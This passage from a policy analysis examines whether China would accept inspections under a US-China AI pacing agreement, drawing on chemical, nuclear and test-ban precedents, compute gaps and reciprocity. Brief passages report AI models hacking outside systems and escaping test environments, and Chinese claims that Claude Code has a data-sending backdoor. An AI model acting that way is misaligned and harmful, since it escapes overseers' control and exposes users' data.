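China was less successful in limiting the use of national intelligence to justify inspections. In 1996 the United States had far better national technical means, such as satellites, than China did, while data from the international network would go to everybody. China opposed treating the two as equivalent grounds for an inspection throughout the talks, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, and China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, listed the point among his disappointments after the treaty's adoption.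 The final text allows a request to rest on either source alone.

Chinese negotiators may have had the recent case of the *Yinhe* in mind. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese freighter of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but a search of its cargo in Saudi Arabia found none.

They did obtain some limits. States must gather their intelligence in line with international law, including respect for sovereignty, and the text uses the term "technical information", which on its face covers a satellite image but not an informant's report. China accepted the result, though it was not satisfied with it. It went on to take part in drafting the manual for on-site inspections and, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2013) told a conference in New York, gave equipment for an inspection exercise planned for 2014.

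An AI treaty would reopen the dispute over intelligence on worse terms for China. No international network can detect a training run the way seismometers detect a nuclear explosion. Suspicion of a hidden data centre would probably come from American satellites, chip sales records, intercepted messages or a whistleblower, and the test-ban treaty's wording would exclude some of these. Beijing would have to accept accusations based largely on its rival's intelligence or help build a neutral source of evidence that does not yet exist. China's natural opening position would be to ask for a "green light" rule with a high threshold. Such a rule could prevent inspections from being launched in time, because evidence of a training run may take only hours to move or wipe, whereas a nuclear explosion leaves traces underground for much longer.

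### What the accepted regimes share, and how AI differs

China consented to each of these regimes, though it could have refused. Three features of the regimes made consent easier.

Equal status is one condition for China's acceptance of inspection. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention accepts the same inspections, and under nuclear safeguards China has the same standing as the four other recognised nuclear powers. Beijing has stayed out of negotiations where it saw the starting positions as unequal, such as the trilateral nuclear talks. A bilateral AI agreement could give China and the United States identical duties on paper, but Chinese leaders might not regard them as equal while American developers hold the lead.

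The regimes also define what inspectors look for. The chemical treaty lists substances, nuclear safeguards track quantities of uranium and plutonium, and the test ban concerns explosions. Inspectors can usually do their work without learning much else about the host, and all three regimes let the host protect unrelated secrets. Inspection of a data centre is harder to limit in this way. The same chips may train a commercial model and later serve a bank, a ministry or the army, and the evidence that distinguishes a permitted training run from a forbidden one may be in the code and data that the operator most wants to hide.

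China also has a say in the bodies that run the inspections. It has taken part in the OPCW's decisions from the beginning, and it helped write the test-ban rules. No comparable organisation exists for frontier AI. Chinese and American policy statements differ even on what role multilateral bodies should have in overseeing AI, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from an American national laboratory.

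A seat on a governing body may reassure Beijing less than it once did. In November 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that OPCW members were resorting to votes where they used to seek consensus. The *Statement by the Delegation of the People's Republic of China* (2022) called the OPCW's "decision on accountability" for chemical attacks an issue of principle. The white paper objects more generally to attempts to go around the convention's own investigation procedures. Beijing may have concluded that a majority can give an inspectorate new powers after China has joined. If so, its negotiators would want an AI treaty that nobody could expand without China's agreement.

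Less encouragingly, none of these regimes has yet given foreigners access to a military capability that China was relying on. China had renounced chemical weapons, and it offered civilian nuclear plants for inspection but kept its weapons complex off the list. The test ban comes closest to an exception, because ending tests limited the development of China's arsenal, and ratification would expose its test site to inspection. But the stations now operating detect explosions from a distance and provide no information about stored warheads.

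Frontier AI is a commercial product and a strategic asset, and Beijing also sees it as a medium of public information that needs political control. China's AI rules grew out of its regulation of cyberspace, which one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes as focused on controlling the information environment, both for political repression and to curb real social harms. Chemical plants don't raise concerns about controlling information, but biology can, as the dispute over the COVID-19 inquiry showed.

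### A bargaining position or a real limit?

The best reason to treat sovereignty as a bargaining position is that China has repeatedly objected to treaties on sovereignty grounds and then signed them. It stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades because it considered the treaty's obligations unbalanced, then joined in 1992. In an oral history from the Wilson Center (2016), a Chinese interviewee explained that "we changed our position because the trend was very clear", and added that China, as a big country, should show willingness while keeping its reservations on some points. In the test-ban talks, China likewise objected to the inspection rules until late in the negotiations. It got the threshold for approving an inspection raised by four votes, lost the argument over the use of intelligence, and accepted the text.

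Chinese officials also call for intrusive verification when it suits them. The white paper supports a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention "with an effective verification mechanism", which the convention has lacked since the 1970s. It also calls for IAEA members to decide by consensus how to safeguard the nuclear-powered submarines that Australia is to acquire with American and British help. A government that thought inspection inherently violated sovereignty could not easily ask for either. But China gives up little by taking these positions, because Washington rejected a draft biological protocol in 2001 and the submarine safeguards would apply to Australia.

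The test-ban treaty requires verification to proceed "on the basis of full respect for the sovereignty of States Parties" and also obliges those parties to permit on-site inspections. Diplomats from China and many other countries agreed to include both provisions in the same article. A mention of sovereignty in a Chinese speech about AI is therefore poor evidence that China would refuse inspections.

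Those who think sovereignty does limit inspection can reply that China's consent has never faced a hard test. No foreign government has demanded entry to a suspicious Chinese site under the chemical treaty, and the test-ban inspections have not taken effect. Routine visits to declared factories show only how China behaves when compliance demands little, but an AI agreement would matter most when China had strong reasons not to comply. One ChinaFile contributor cites critics who accuse Beijing of a long history of dissembling in arms control. The contributor concedes that they may be right but gives no examples, and the chemical and safeguards records do not obviously support so broad a charge.

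China's consistent secrecy about its nuclear forces is a stronger argument for a real limit on inspection. The foreign ministry describes its approach as "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security", which in practice means explaining its nuclear policies but withholding details of its forces. It calls China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first its most practical transparency measure, although outsiders cannot inspect a pledge. If Chinese leaders come to see their best AI systems as they see their missiles, they may offer declarations of intent where Washington wants access.

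China's failure to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty is only limited evidence that sovereignty rules out inspection. The United States has not ratified the treaty either, and China may be waiting for it to do so rather than resisting inspectors.

On balance, the record suggests that sovereignty does not rule out inspection in general. A treaty can resolve the legal objection. Negotiators have addressed the political objection before through voting thresholds, international staff and penalties for abuse, although the resulting test-ban inspections might be very difficult to start. There is no similar history of compromise on the regime-security objection, because earlier inspections seldom affected the party's control of information. That objection would also be stronger for some kinds of AI inspection than for others. Counting chips in a declared commercial data centre is close to what OPCW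 inspectors already do in China's chemical plants. Reading a model's training data, interviewing its engineers without an official present, or entering an undeclared cluster that the army uses would have no precedent in China.

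## Does the capability gap rule out a deal?

A government willing to admit inspectors might still refuse the limit they would be checking. The United States leads China in frontier AI, so if both countries froze their capabilities at current levels and inspectors ensured compliance, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Good verification makes such a freeze worse for China, because under a loosely checked agreement it might catch up secretly.

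Chinese commentators often raise this objection. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026), accuses Washington of using AI talks to lock other nations into permanent disadvantage. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, criticises an Anthropic policy paper that describes a future in which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules.

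China has some grounds for suspicion. Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 called for slower AI development but also proposed measures that would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Even some Americans who favour selling chips to China want to keep it behind. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recommends exporting enough to earn revenue while maintaining a fixed American advantage in computing power.

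American supporters of pacing have a reason to want a US lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, describes their reasoning. They argue that if AI that builds better AI is dangerous enough to require limits on the pace of development, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. But a slowdown looks unfair in Beijing because of the same lead that makes it look safe in Washington.

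### How far behind China is

The gap between released models is small. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, is more cautious in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), noting that the developers of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, concede in their technical report that it lags behind the strongest closed American systems.

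Comparisons of released models also omit models that American companies have not released. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked into outside systems, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for American Progress. The real gap is therefore probably wider than it appears from published scores.

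In computing power the gap is much larger. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, and models two American policies:

- If Washington enforces its controls strictly, the American advantage in 2027 doubles from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 it reaches 17 times if China's own chip production grows slowly, or falls to 5 times if production grows fast.
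- If Washington takes a more commercial approach and lets Chinese firms rent compute through American cloud companies, the advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 times by 2030, again depending on China's chip production.

American policy moved towards strict enforcement in November. On the 16th, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting American chips in data centres outside China, a practice they had relied on. According to Rhodium Group, the rule also requires export licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion to China, most of them in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

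The most advanced American chip that China may still buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is a generation old. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for it as China tried to build its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind". However, AI Frontiers cites reports of Chinese orders for more than two million H200s. Both accounts could be right, since companies can place orders that their government does not let them complete. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, published by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, noted that Beijing had not yet approved H200 imports. Chinese officials may distrust American chips, or may want to guarantee customers for domestic ones. Either way, they seem willing to accept a larger capability gap for now to become less dependent on American chips.

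The two governments also disagree about why Chinese models are so close to American ones despite China having fewer chips. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale", and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that there was no evidence (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). The dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September three US security agencies described Chinese distillation as "aggressive" and "malicious". China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

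If Washington is right that Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, China's position is weaker than the benchmarks imply, because those developers would fall behind if they lost access. Distillation would also complicate verification. An inspector checking a Chinese model's training data might find outputs from American models, and Washington could use that finding to justify sanctions.

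### Why openness might cost China more

A related objection is that a weaker country can benefit from uncertainty about its strength, which inspections would remove. China's small nuclear arsenal long relied partly on concealment to survive, since an enemy that knew the number and location of the missiles could plan to destroy them. The United States had many more weapons, so it could publish how many it had with less risk.

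A count of China's AI chips would reveal how many it has, which domestic chips work well enough to use, and how many American chips reached the country illegally. Asia Times reports that Chinese firms have bought Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies. An honest declaration could give Washington a list of firms to punish. In late November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. A Chinese data centre operator would reasonably expect the same treatment.

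The objection is much weaker for models than for chips. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of many of their best systems, and anyone can download and test them. American developers keep theirs secret, so they would have more to lose from inspections of models and training methods, while China would have more to lose from disclosing its hardware. Negotiators could use this difference, for instance by promising that neither side would base export penalties on chip declarations.

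### The nuclear precedent

In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration pressed China to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear weapons. Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, replied on 8 July 2020 that China would happily join the next day if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this was not going to happen. At the time the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 5,800 American warheads and 320 Chinese ones, a ratio of 18 to 1.

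The ratio has since halved. By the institute's count, the United States had about 5,200 warheads in January 2025 and China had at least 600. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China's position has barely changed. In August 2025 Guo Jiakun called the idea of China joining three-way talks "neither reasonable nor realistic". When New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, the foreign ministry repeated that China's forces were on a different scale and that China would not join disarmament talks at this stage.

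Fu's offer was a debating point, but China has consistently held that the stronger powers must reduce their arsenals before it accepts a limit. Beijing did not change its mind about nuclear talks when the gap narrowed, so Chinese progress in AI might not make it more willing to accept a cap on AI either.

The nuclear test ban shows that a capability gap does not always rule out a deal. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45. A ban on further tests would preserve the American advantage in test data indefinitely, yet China signed it after completing a final series of its own. Chinese leaders apparently did not need equality in testing once they had enough data for the warheads they planned. The ban also did not limit the number of weapons, so China was free to keep enlarging its arsenal, as it has done.

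Comparisons with the Cold War may put Chinese officials off. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column in the American outlet Townhall, recounts a conversation in Beijing about nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the Chinese counterpart replied. This is one remark from an unnamed person, but a government that has studied the Soviet collapse would understandably not want to be in the Soviet Union's position in a new agreement.

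### Ten units against two

Whether a limit locks in the gap depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute for developing frontier AI and China has 2. These numbers are illustrative, but the ratio is not far below Rhodium Group's estimates.

| Rule | United States | China | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current levels | Stays at 10 | Stays at 2 | Preserved at 5 to 1 |
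| Equal ceiling of 10 | Stays at 10 | May grow from 2 to 10 | China can close it if it can get the chips |
| Equal ceiling of 2 | Falls from 10 to 2 | Stays at 2 | Closed while the agreement lasts |
| Ban on one dangerous capability | May grow beyond 10 | May grow beyond 2 | Left to competition |

Of the four, only the freeze locks in the ranking by design, and it does so only for compute. Developers could still find better algorithms, and Chinese companies have had to become good at getting more out of fewer chips. But a Chinese negotiator would have trouble defending a treaty that allowed China one fifth as much compute as the United States.

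An equal ceiling of 10 units would stop US compute growth at once but leave China room to grow. China would reach the ceiling in a little over two years if its compute doubled every year, or in about four if it grew by 50 per cent a year. This assumes that China can make or buy the chips. If American export controls kept it at 2 units, the equal ceiling would have the same effect as a freeze, so Beijing would probably care more about the controls than about the height of the ceiling.

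The ceiling of 2 is the AI version of Fu Cong's offer. It would close the gap immediately, but the United States would have to switch off 8 units or use them only for permitted work, such as answering users' questions. Unless somebody destroyed those chips, the United States could leave the agreement and return to 10 units within weeks, while China would still have 2. American developers would also keep the models they had already trained. The equality would therefore last only as long as the agreement, and it is hard to imagine the United States accepting even that. The training cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require even more, since both countries would have to drop below their current level.

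A ban on one dangerous capability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, would let China keep trying to overtake the United States in everything else. But if the ban applied only to new models and the United States already had one with exceptional hacking abilities, it would keep a weapon that China was forbidden to build. Access to such models is already a grievance. A commentary in China-US Focus describes Anthropic's decision to offer its Mythos model only to selected governments and companies as the creation of "an exclusive AI club". A capability ban would have to cover existing systems to be acceptable to the country that lacks them.

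The capability gap gives China a strong reason to reject a freeze, but much less reason to reject a narrow ban or a ceiling it could realistically reach. A ceiling would still be hard to negotiate, because the terms that answer China's objection would require the United States to give up its lead. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, likewise considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

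### How China answered the calls for pacing

When Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar concerns. At a press conference two days later, Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, ABC News reported. Guo rejected Amodei's reasoning and his proposals on China, but he did not rule out a limit negotiated by both countries.

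The commerce ministry's position is less clear. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), citing Global Times, reported that the ministry had called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony. But the Global Times article presents the ministry's comments as a reply to the distillation charges, made days before the essay appeared, so the ministry may not have been talking about pacing.

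State media went further than the officials. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The paper also interviewed experts who thought the proposal insincere. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that no company would slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University attributed Amodei's position partly to competition from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, accused technology companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to raise their value, but warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

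Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, is the most senior adviser to have publicly rejected pacing, and he did so on its merits. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy, which is compatible with testing rules but not with a general cap. His remark is not government policy, but it suggests that opposition to a cap does not depend only on who proposes it.

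Some people building Chinese models worry about the race they are in. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in September that slacking off would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." In the same post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu ends by opposing any future in which Anthropic controls the most advanced AI. Liu would apparently have reason to welcome a slowdown that bound everybody, but not one that kept Anthropic in front.

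China's state broadcaster came closest to naming terms in a post shortly before the September talks. It asked the United States to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and to show that any rules applied equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This resembles the ban on a dangerous capability, one of the four rules in the example. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Beijing's hostility to a broader slowdown probably reflects current geopolitics and may not last (Leicht and Singer 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

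### Trading chip controls for a deal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) assumes that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. It argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten to "throttle" Chinese AI, most obviously by restricting trade in chips and computing power, and to give up throttling in return for an agreement that paces both countries.

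The threat would work by changing what Beijing expects to happen without a deal. In the example, an equal ceiling of 10 units might look unattractive to China if it expected to reach 20 without an agreement, but it would look generous if restrictions would otherwise hold China at 2 while the United States grew to 20. Rhodium Group's estimates suggest the threat has some force, since strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027.

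But the threat is somewhat weaker than when Goldstein and Salib published their proposal in October, because Washington has already carried out part of it with the November rule restricting remote access to American chips. Washington could still offer to lift the restrictions, but Beijing might not concede much in return. Chinese officials expect the United States to cut off chips whenever it chooses, and a temporary pause does not change that expectation, as Perry World House argues. The low demand for licensed H200s is consistent with this.

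China can also retaliate. It has withheld shipments of critical minerals and magnets in earlier trade disputes and has reduced its dependence on the American market, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation will help keep Washington from fully committing to strict controls. American leverage also may not last, because rapid growth in Chinese chip production would cut the American advantage to about fivefold by 2030, even under strict enforcement.

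Threatening to hold back China's AI unless it signs would also have a political drawback. Chinese officials and state media already describe American safety proposals as containment, and the threat would support that description. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wanted it while restricting China's access to frontier compute. One possible answer, from Goldstein and Salib, is that the restrictions would end when cooperation began. That makes their proposal more promising as an exchange than as an ultimatum.

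The United States restricts chip exports to China partly because it cannot see how China uses the chips. If inspectors could confirm that Chinese data centres stayed under an agreed ceiling, selling chips to China would be less risky for Washington. China could still keep the chips if the agreement collapsed, so Washington would probably want to release them gradually as China showed that it was complying.

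### Why a country that is behind might want to slow down

Without a slowdown, China might fall further behind, although the lock-in argument assumes it would catch up. According to Rhodium Group, the central uncertainty is whether AI that autonomously builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive advantage or whether its effects would spread gradually. If the advantage is decisive, the country with several times more compute will probably gain it first, and a freeze at a 5 to 1 compute disadvantage would be better for China than a race that ends at 50 to 1.

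A follower also learns from the leader's mistakes. When American developers disclose that their models have escaped from test environments, Chinese developers learn what can go wrong without having the same accident. A verified slowdown would give them more time to apply these lessons and could show them more of what happens inside American laboratories. It would also give Chinese chipmakers time to improve, because a cap on training runs would not stop them from building better factories.

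Beijing may have a further reason to want American laboratories to slow down. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable American model more than a Chinese one, because it believes it can manage its own companies. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule wherever it was built. The report cites no Chinese official who says this, so the argument is an inference about the party's interests, but it fits Xi's repeated emphasis on keeping AI under human control.

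China would benefit most if the United States slowed down alone. Amodei has called that possibility the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, and Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September "because the Chinese won't pause". While American developers are discussing voluntary restraint, Beijing can criticise the idea, wait to see whether they go ahead, and gain ground if they do. It has a reason to negotiate only if it believes the Americans will not slow down unless China does too.

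Much therefore depends on how Chinese leaders expect the capability gap to change. If they expect to overtake the United States within a few years, almost any cap would look like an attempt to stop them. Global Times encourages that expectation, and the benchmark scores make it plausible. If they expect the chip shortage to hold China back for the rest of the decade, an equal cap would be worth accepting if it came with access to chips. Their public statements do not settle which they expect, and a government that feared falling behind would have good reason not to admit it before negotiations began.

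## Whether reciprocal obligations would be enough

Reciprocity means that both sides accept the same obligations and scrutiny. It would not close the capability gap, but if inspectors counted chips in Hangzhou, they would also count them in Texas.

Both governments favour the word "reciprocity", though they don't always mean the same thing by it. In November Bessent said he wanted a constructive relationship with China based on "balanced reciprocity". *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, replied that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

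### Three demands in one word

Someone who asks for reciprocity may want the same rules on paper, the same burden in practice, or a shared role in writing the rules.

Identical rules are the easiest form of reciprocity to write into a treaty. A single sentence could require both countries to declare their large data centres and admit inspectors.

Equal burdens are harder to arrange because the two countries' AI industries differ. Suppose the United States declares 50 data centres and China 10, and each country hosts five random inspections a year. Each Chinese site would then have a 50 per cent chance of a visit, and each American site only 10 per cent. To give American sites the same chance, the United States would have to host 25 inspections. Both arrangements could be called reciprocal, so each country could argue for the one it prefers.

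Joint drafting matters because whoever defines a dangerous capability can choose a definition that suits its own companies. In May, Bessent gave Beijing reason to worry about this. He spoke of building American practices and values into AI models and then spreading them worldwide, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

### Asking the United States to go first

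Yuyuantantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026) set out the most detailed Chinese terms on 30 August 2026, about three weeks before the New York talks. Yuyuantantian is an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, and Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes it as often used to signal official thinking.

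Most of the post is an attack on Anthropic, particularly its AI programming tool, Claude Code. According to Yuyuantantian, China's industry ministry had warned more than a month earlier that the tool contained a backdoor that could send a user's region and identity markers to remote servers without consent. Xiao Qian wrote in an article published by Tsinghua CISS that Alibaba banned Claude internally after a Chinese vulnerability database issued a similar finding.

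Yuyuantantian also collected complaints from the code-sharing site GitHub. In January a developer outside China noticed that Claude Code was contacting one website every few seconds. Others reported that it sent Anthropic the names of sites before the user had authorised it to visit them. The account also objected to a setting that skips requests for permission, and to an automatic mode, on by default since 14 August, that uses a built-in classifier to determine which actions may proceed.

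The permission-skipping setting is poor evidence of anything covert, because users have to turn it on themselves and its name begins with "dangerously". The reports of undisclosed traffic would be more serious if accurate. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, which had asked outside American office hours. But all these complaints concern how a product treats its users, so even settling them all would reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models.

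Yuyuantantian also reported that Anthropic had spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and had given $40 million to an organisation concerned with regulating AI risks. In its view, the company helps define which models are dangerous while being subject to the resulting regulation.

The post ends with two principles. First, governments must separate real security threats from technological competition, and all participants must draw that line together. Capabilities that could cause serious harm "can be jointly tested and jointly restricted", while normal research and commercial use should be free from secret interference. Second, the United States must prove that safety rules bind its own companies before the two countries can begin substantive discussions.

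The second principle is narrower in Chinese than in Bloomberg's summary, which described it as a demand that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Yuyuantantian asks rhetorically whether Washington should first investigate its own companies, have them disclose the purpose, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and submit them to a third-party audit. In context, these mechanisms appear to be the features that detect who and where a user is. Yuyuantantian names no auditor and sets no standard of proof. Its demand is not quite reciprocal, because it asks the United States to go first and offers no audit of any Chinese company in return.

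Washington's record partly supports the complaint. Yuyuantantian points out that the White House, while drafting its order on frontier models, cut the period of government access before release from 90 days to 30 and stressed that participation was voluntary. But the US Commerce Department required Anthropic in June to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). So Washington can restrain an American company when it wants to, though an order that cuts off foreigners is unlikely to persuade Beijing that the rules are even-handed. It is less clear whether Washington could bind itself for years.

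The talks went ahead without any public sign that the United States had met the condition. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) called the incident channel an important breakthrough. The condition may have been only a bargaining position, or the September talks may not have counted as substantive. Yuyuantantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), a 1 October post about the "low-hanging fruit" of AI cooperation, cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short and that the two countries had mainly stated their attitudes and concerns. The post did not repeat the account's demand that the United States go first.

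### Who draws the line

Chinese scholars had asked for joint rule-making well before August. Cai Cuihong's *Shared safety responsibility* (2026) proposed reciprocity, boundaries and openness as principles for cooperation. China Daily published it in May, during Trump's visit to Beijing.

Cai's principle of reciprocity means that the two countries should exchange views on how to classify risks, report incidents and evaluate models, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She rejects a process in which "one side writes the standards" and the other submits to inspection. Her principle of boundaries means that talks should cover specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command, and that security should not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her third principle,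 openness, means giving developing countries and international bodies a part in governance, so a treaty between only the United States and China might not satisfy it even if it met the other two.

Cai also says China would not accept one country's test results as international compliance standards, and she warns against using safety evaluation as a "pretext" for intrusive audits of a model's weights, the data behind it or the main details of its engineering. Joint rules and a neutral laboratory could resolve her objection to one-sided testing, but her objection to intrusive audits does not depend on who conducts them or whether American companies undergo them too. The word "pretext" may leave room for an audit with a genuine safety purpose. Read strictly, though, her limits would prevent inspectors from examining the code and data that distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted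 one, even under a fully reciprocal treaty. She does not mention chips, electricity use or visits to data centres, so checks of those would be easier to propose, but her silence does not mean China would allow them.

Chinese commentators also disagree about where China and the United States should draw the line between competition and cooperation. Zhang Rui (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary for the business outlet Yicai, suggests "competition red lines" combined with a list of areas for cooperation. The two countries would keep strict controls on military AI, advanced chip design and the ability to attack critical infrastructure, and would cooperate on safety, basic science and technical standards. This would exclude some of the most dangerous capabilities from cooperation, whereas Yuyuantantian wants the two countries to test and restrict harmful capabilities jointly, which makes its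 proposal the only one of the two that would give inspectors anything important to check.

Agreeing on vocabulary will also take work. A researcher who works with Western AI safety groups told Yuyuantantian that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". The account adds that Americans tend to worry about AI causing a catastrophe for humanity, while the Chinese side is more concerned with specific harms from its use. It also argues that rules written under American leadership without Chinese participation would not gain wide acceptance.

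### Does reciprocity include chips?

Another official source, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, made a broader demand in a commentary on AI cooperation published on 1 June 2026. The commentary appeared under the name Zhong Sheng, which the paper uses for articles on foreign affairs, and its English version is *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026). Tian (2026), in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, called it one of Beijing's clearest accounts of how AI fits into the China-U.S. relationship.

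Zhong Sheng wants cooperation "on the basis of mutual respect" and notes that China and the United States once co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly. The Chinese text in People's Daily identifies the obstacles as American limits on investment, chip exports and cloud services. It promises that China will defend its right to develop and calls on the United States to meet China halfway.

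Trivium China's newsletter *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) read Zhong Sheng's commentary as conditional. If so, the conditions are about trade. The commentary does not mention inspection or audits, or say that talks must wait until the restrictions end. Still, a government that regards chip controls as a breach of mutual respect might find equal inspection insufficient. The Fudan analysis of the May summit calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue.

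The H200 chip sales show how China responds to one-sided checking. According to the same Fudan University analysis, American rules from January 2026 require the chips to pass through the United States for testing before they reach Chinese buyers, and this requirement raised Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. Negotiators should expect similar suspicion of any monitoring device that only American engineers have handled.

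### The same rule can cost one side more

Because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights and most leading American ones do not, identical rules can impose very different costs.

| Rule for both countries | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Testers receive a model's weights before release | High, because the weights are trade secrets | Low for any model whose developer will publish the weights anyway |
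| No developer may publish the weights of a model with a dangerous capability | Low, because most leading developers do not publish them | High, because open release attracts users abroad |
| Each country declares all its large data centres and chips | More sites to declare and open | Fewer sites, but smuggled chips could lead to sanctions |

The second rule would hurt a Chinese commercial strategy that is working. Fudan University reports that developers around the world increasingly build on Chinese open models, and that Chinese technical frameworks and cloud services may spread with them. Cai's warning about restrictions on open-source models suggests Chinese negotiators would notice the imbalance. Yet the rule has a safety purpose, since a company can withdraw a dangerous closed model but nobody can recall published weights.

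Another imbalance is that American laboratories are private companies that can resist their own government. Yuyuantantian itself describes how Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over who should control the military's use of its models. An American laboratory might challenge an inspection in court, and Beijing could mistake the delay for evasion. Many Chinese developers are private too, but the party-state has more ways to make them cooperate, so it could get inspectors in quickly or help the developers hide something.

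A leak would also harm the two countries differently. If Chinese inspectors passed an American company's training methods to its Chinese competitors, the company would lose much of its commercial advantage, and Washington would have difficulty proving how it happened. American inspectors could also pass on what they saw, but Chinese officials would probably worry more about what a laboratory's data revealed about the state's own activities. A Chinese engineer who reported a breach would run a much greater risk than an American engineer, who could take it to a newspaper or a member of Congress. Under the same treaty, China would therefore probably learn more from American whistleblowers than the United States would from Chinese ones.

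Negotiators could balance obligations across the whole agreement instead of within each rule. The United States might give testers more access to models, for example, while China gave inspectors more information about chips. China has accepted an unequal burden before. It hosts the most chemical weapons inspections of any country because its chemical industry is the largest. If AI inspections were also based on industry size, the United States would host more of them than China, and American negotiators would have to defend that at home.

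### An opening, a delay or a look inside American laboratories

Different parts of the Chinese government could support demands for reciprocity for different reasons. The foreign ministry might want an agreement, the security services might want information, and the industry ministry might want time.

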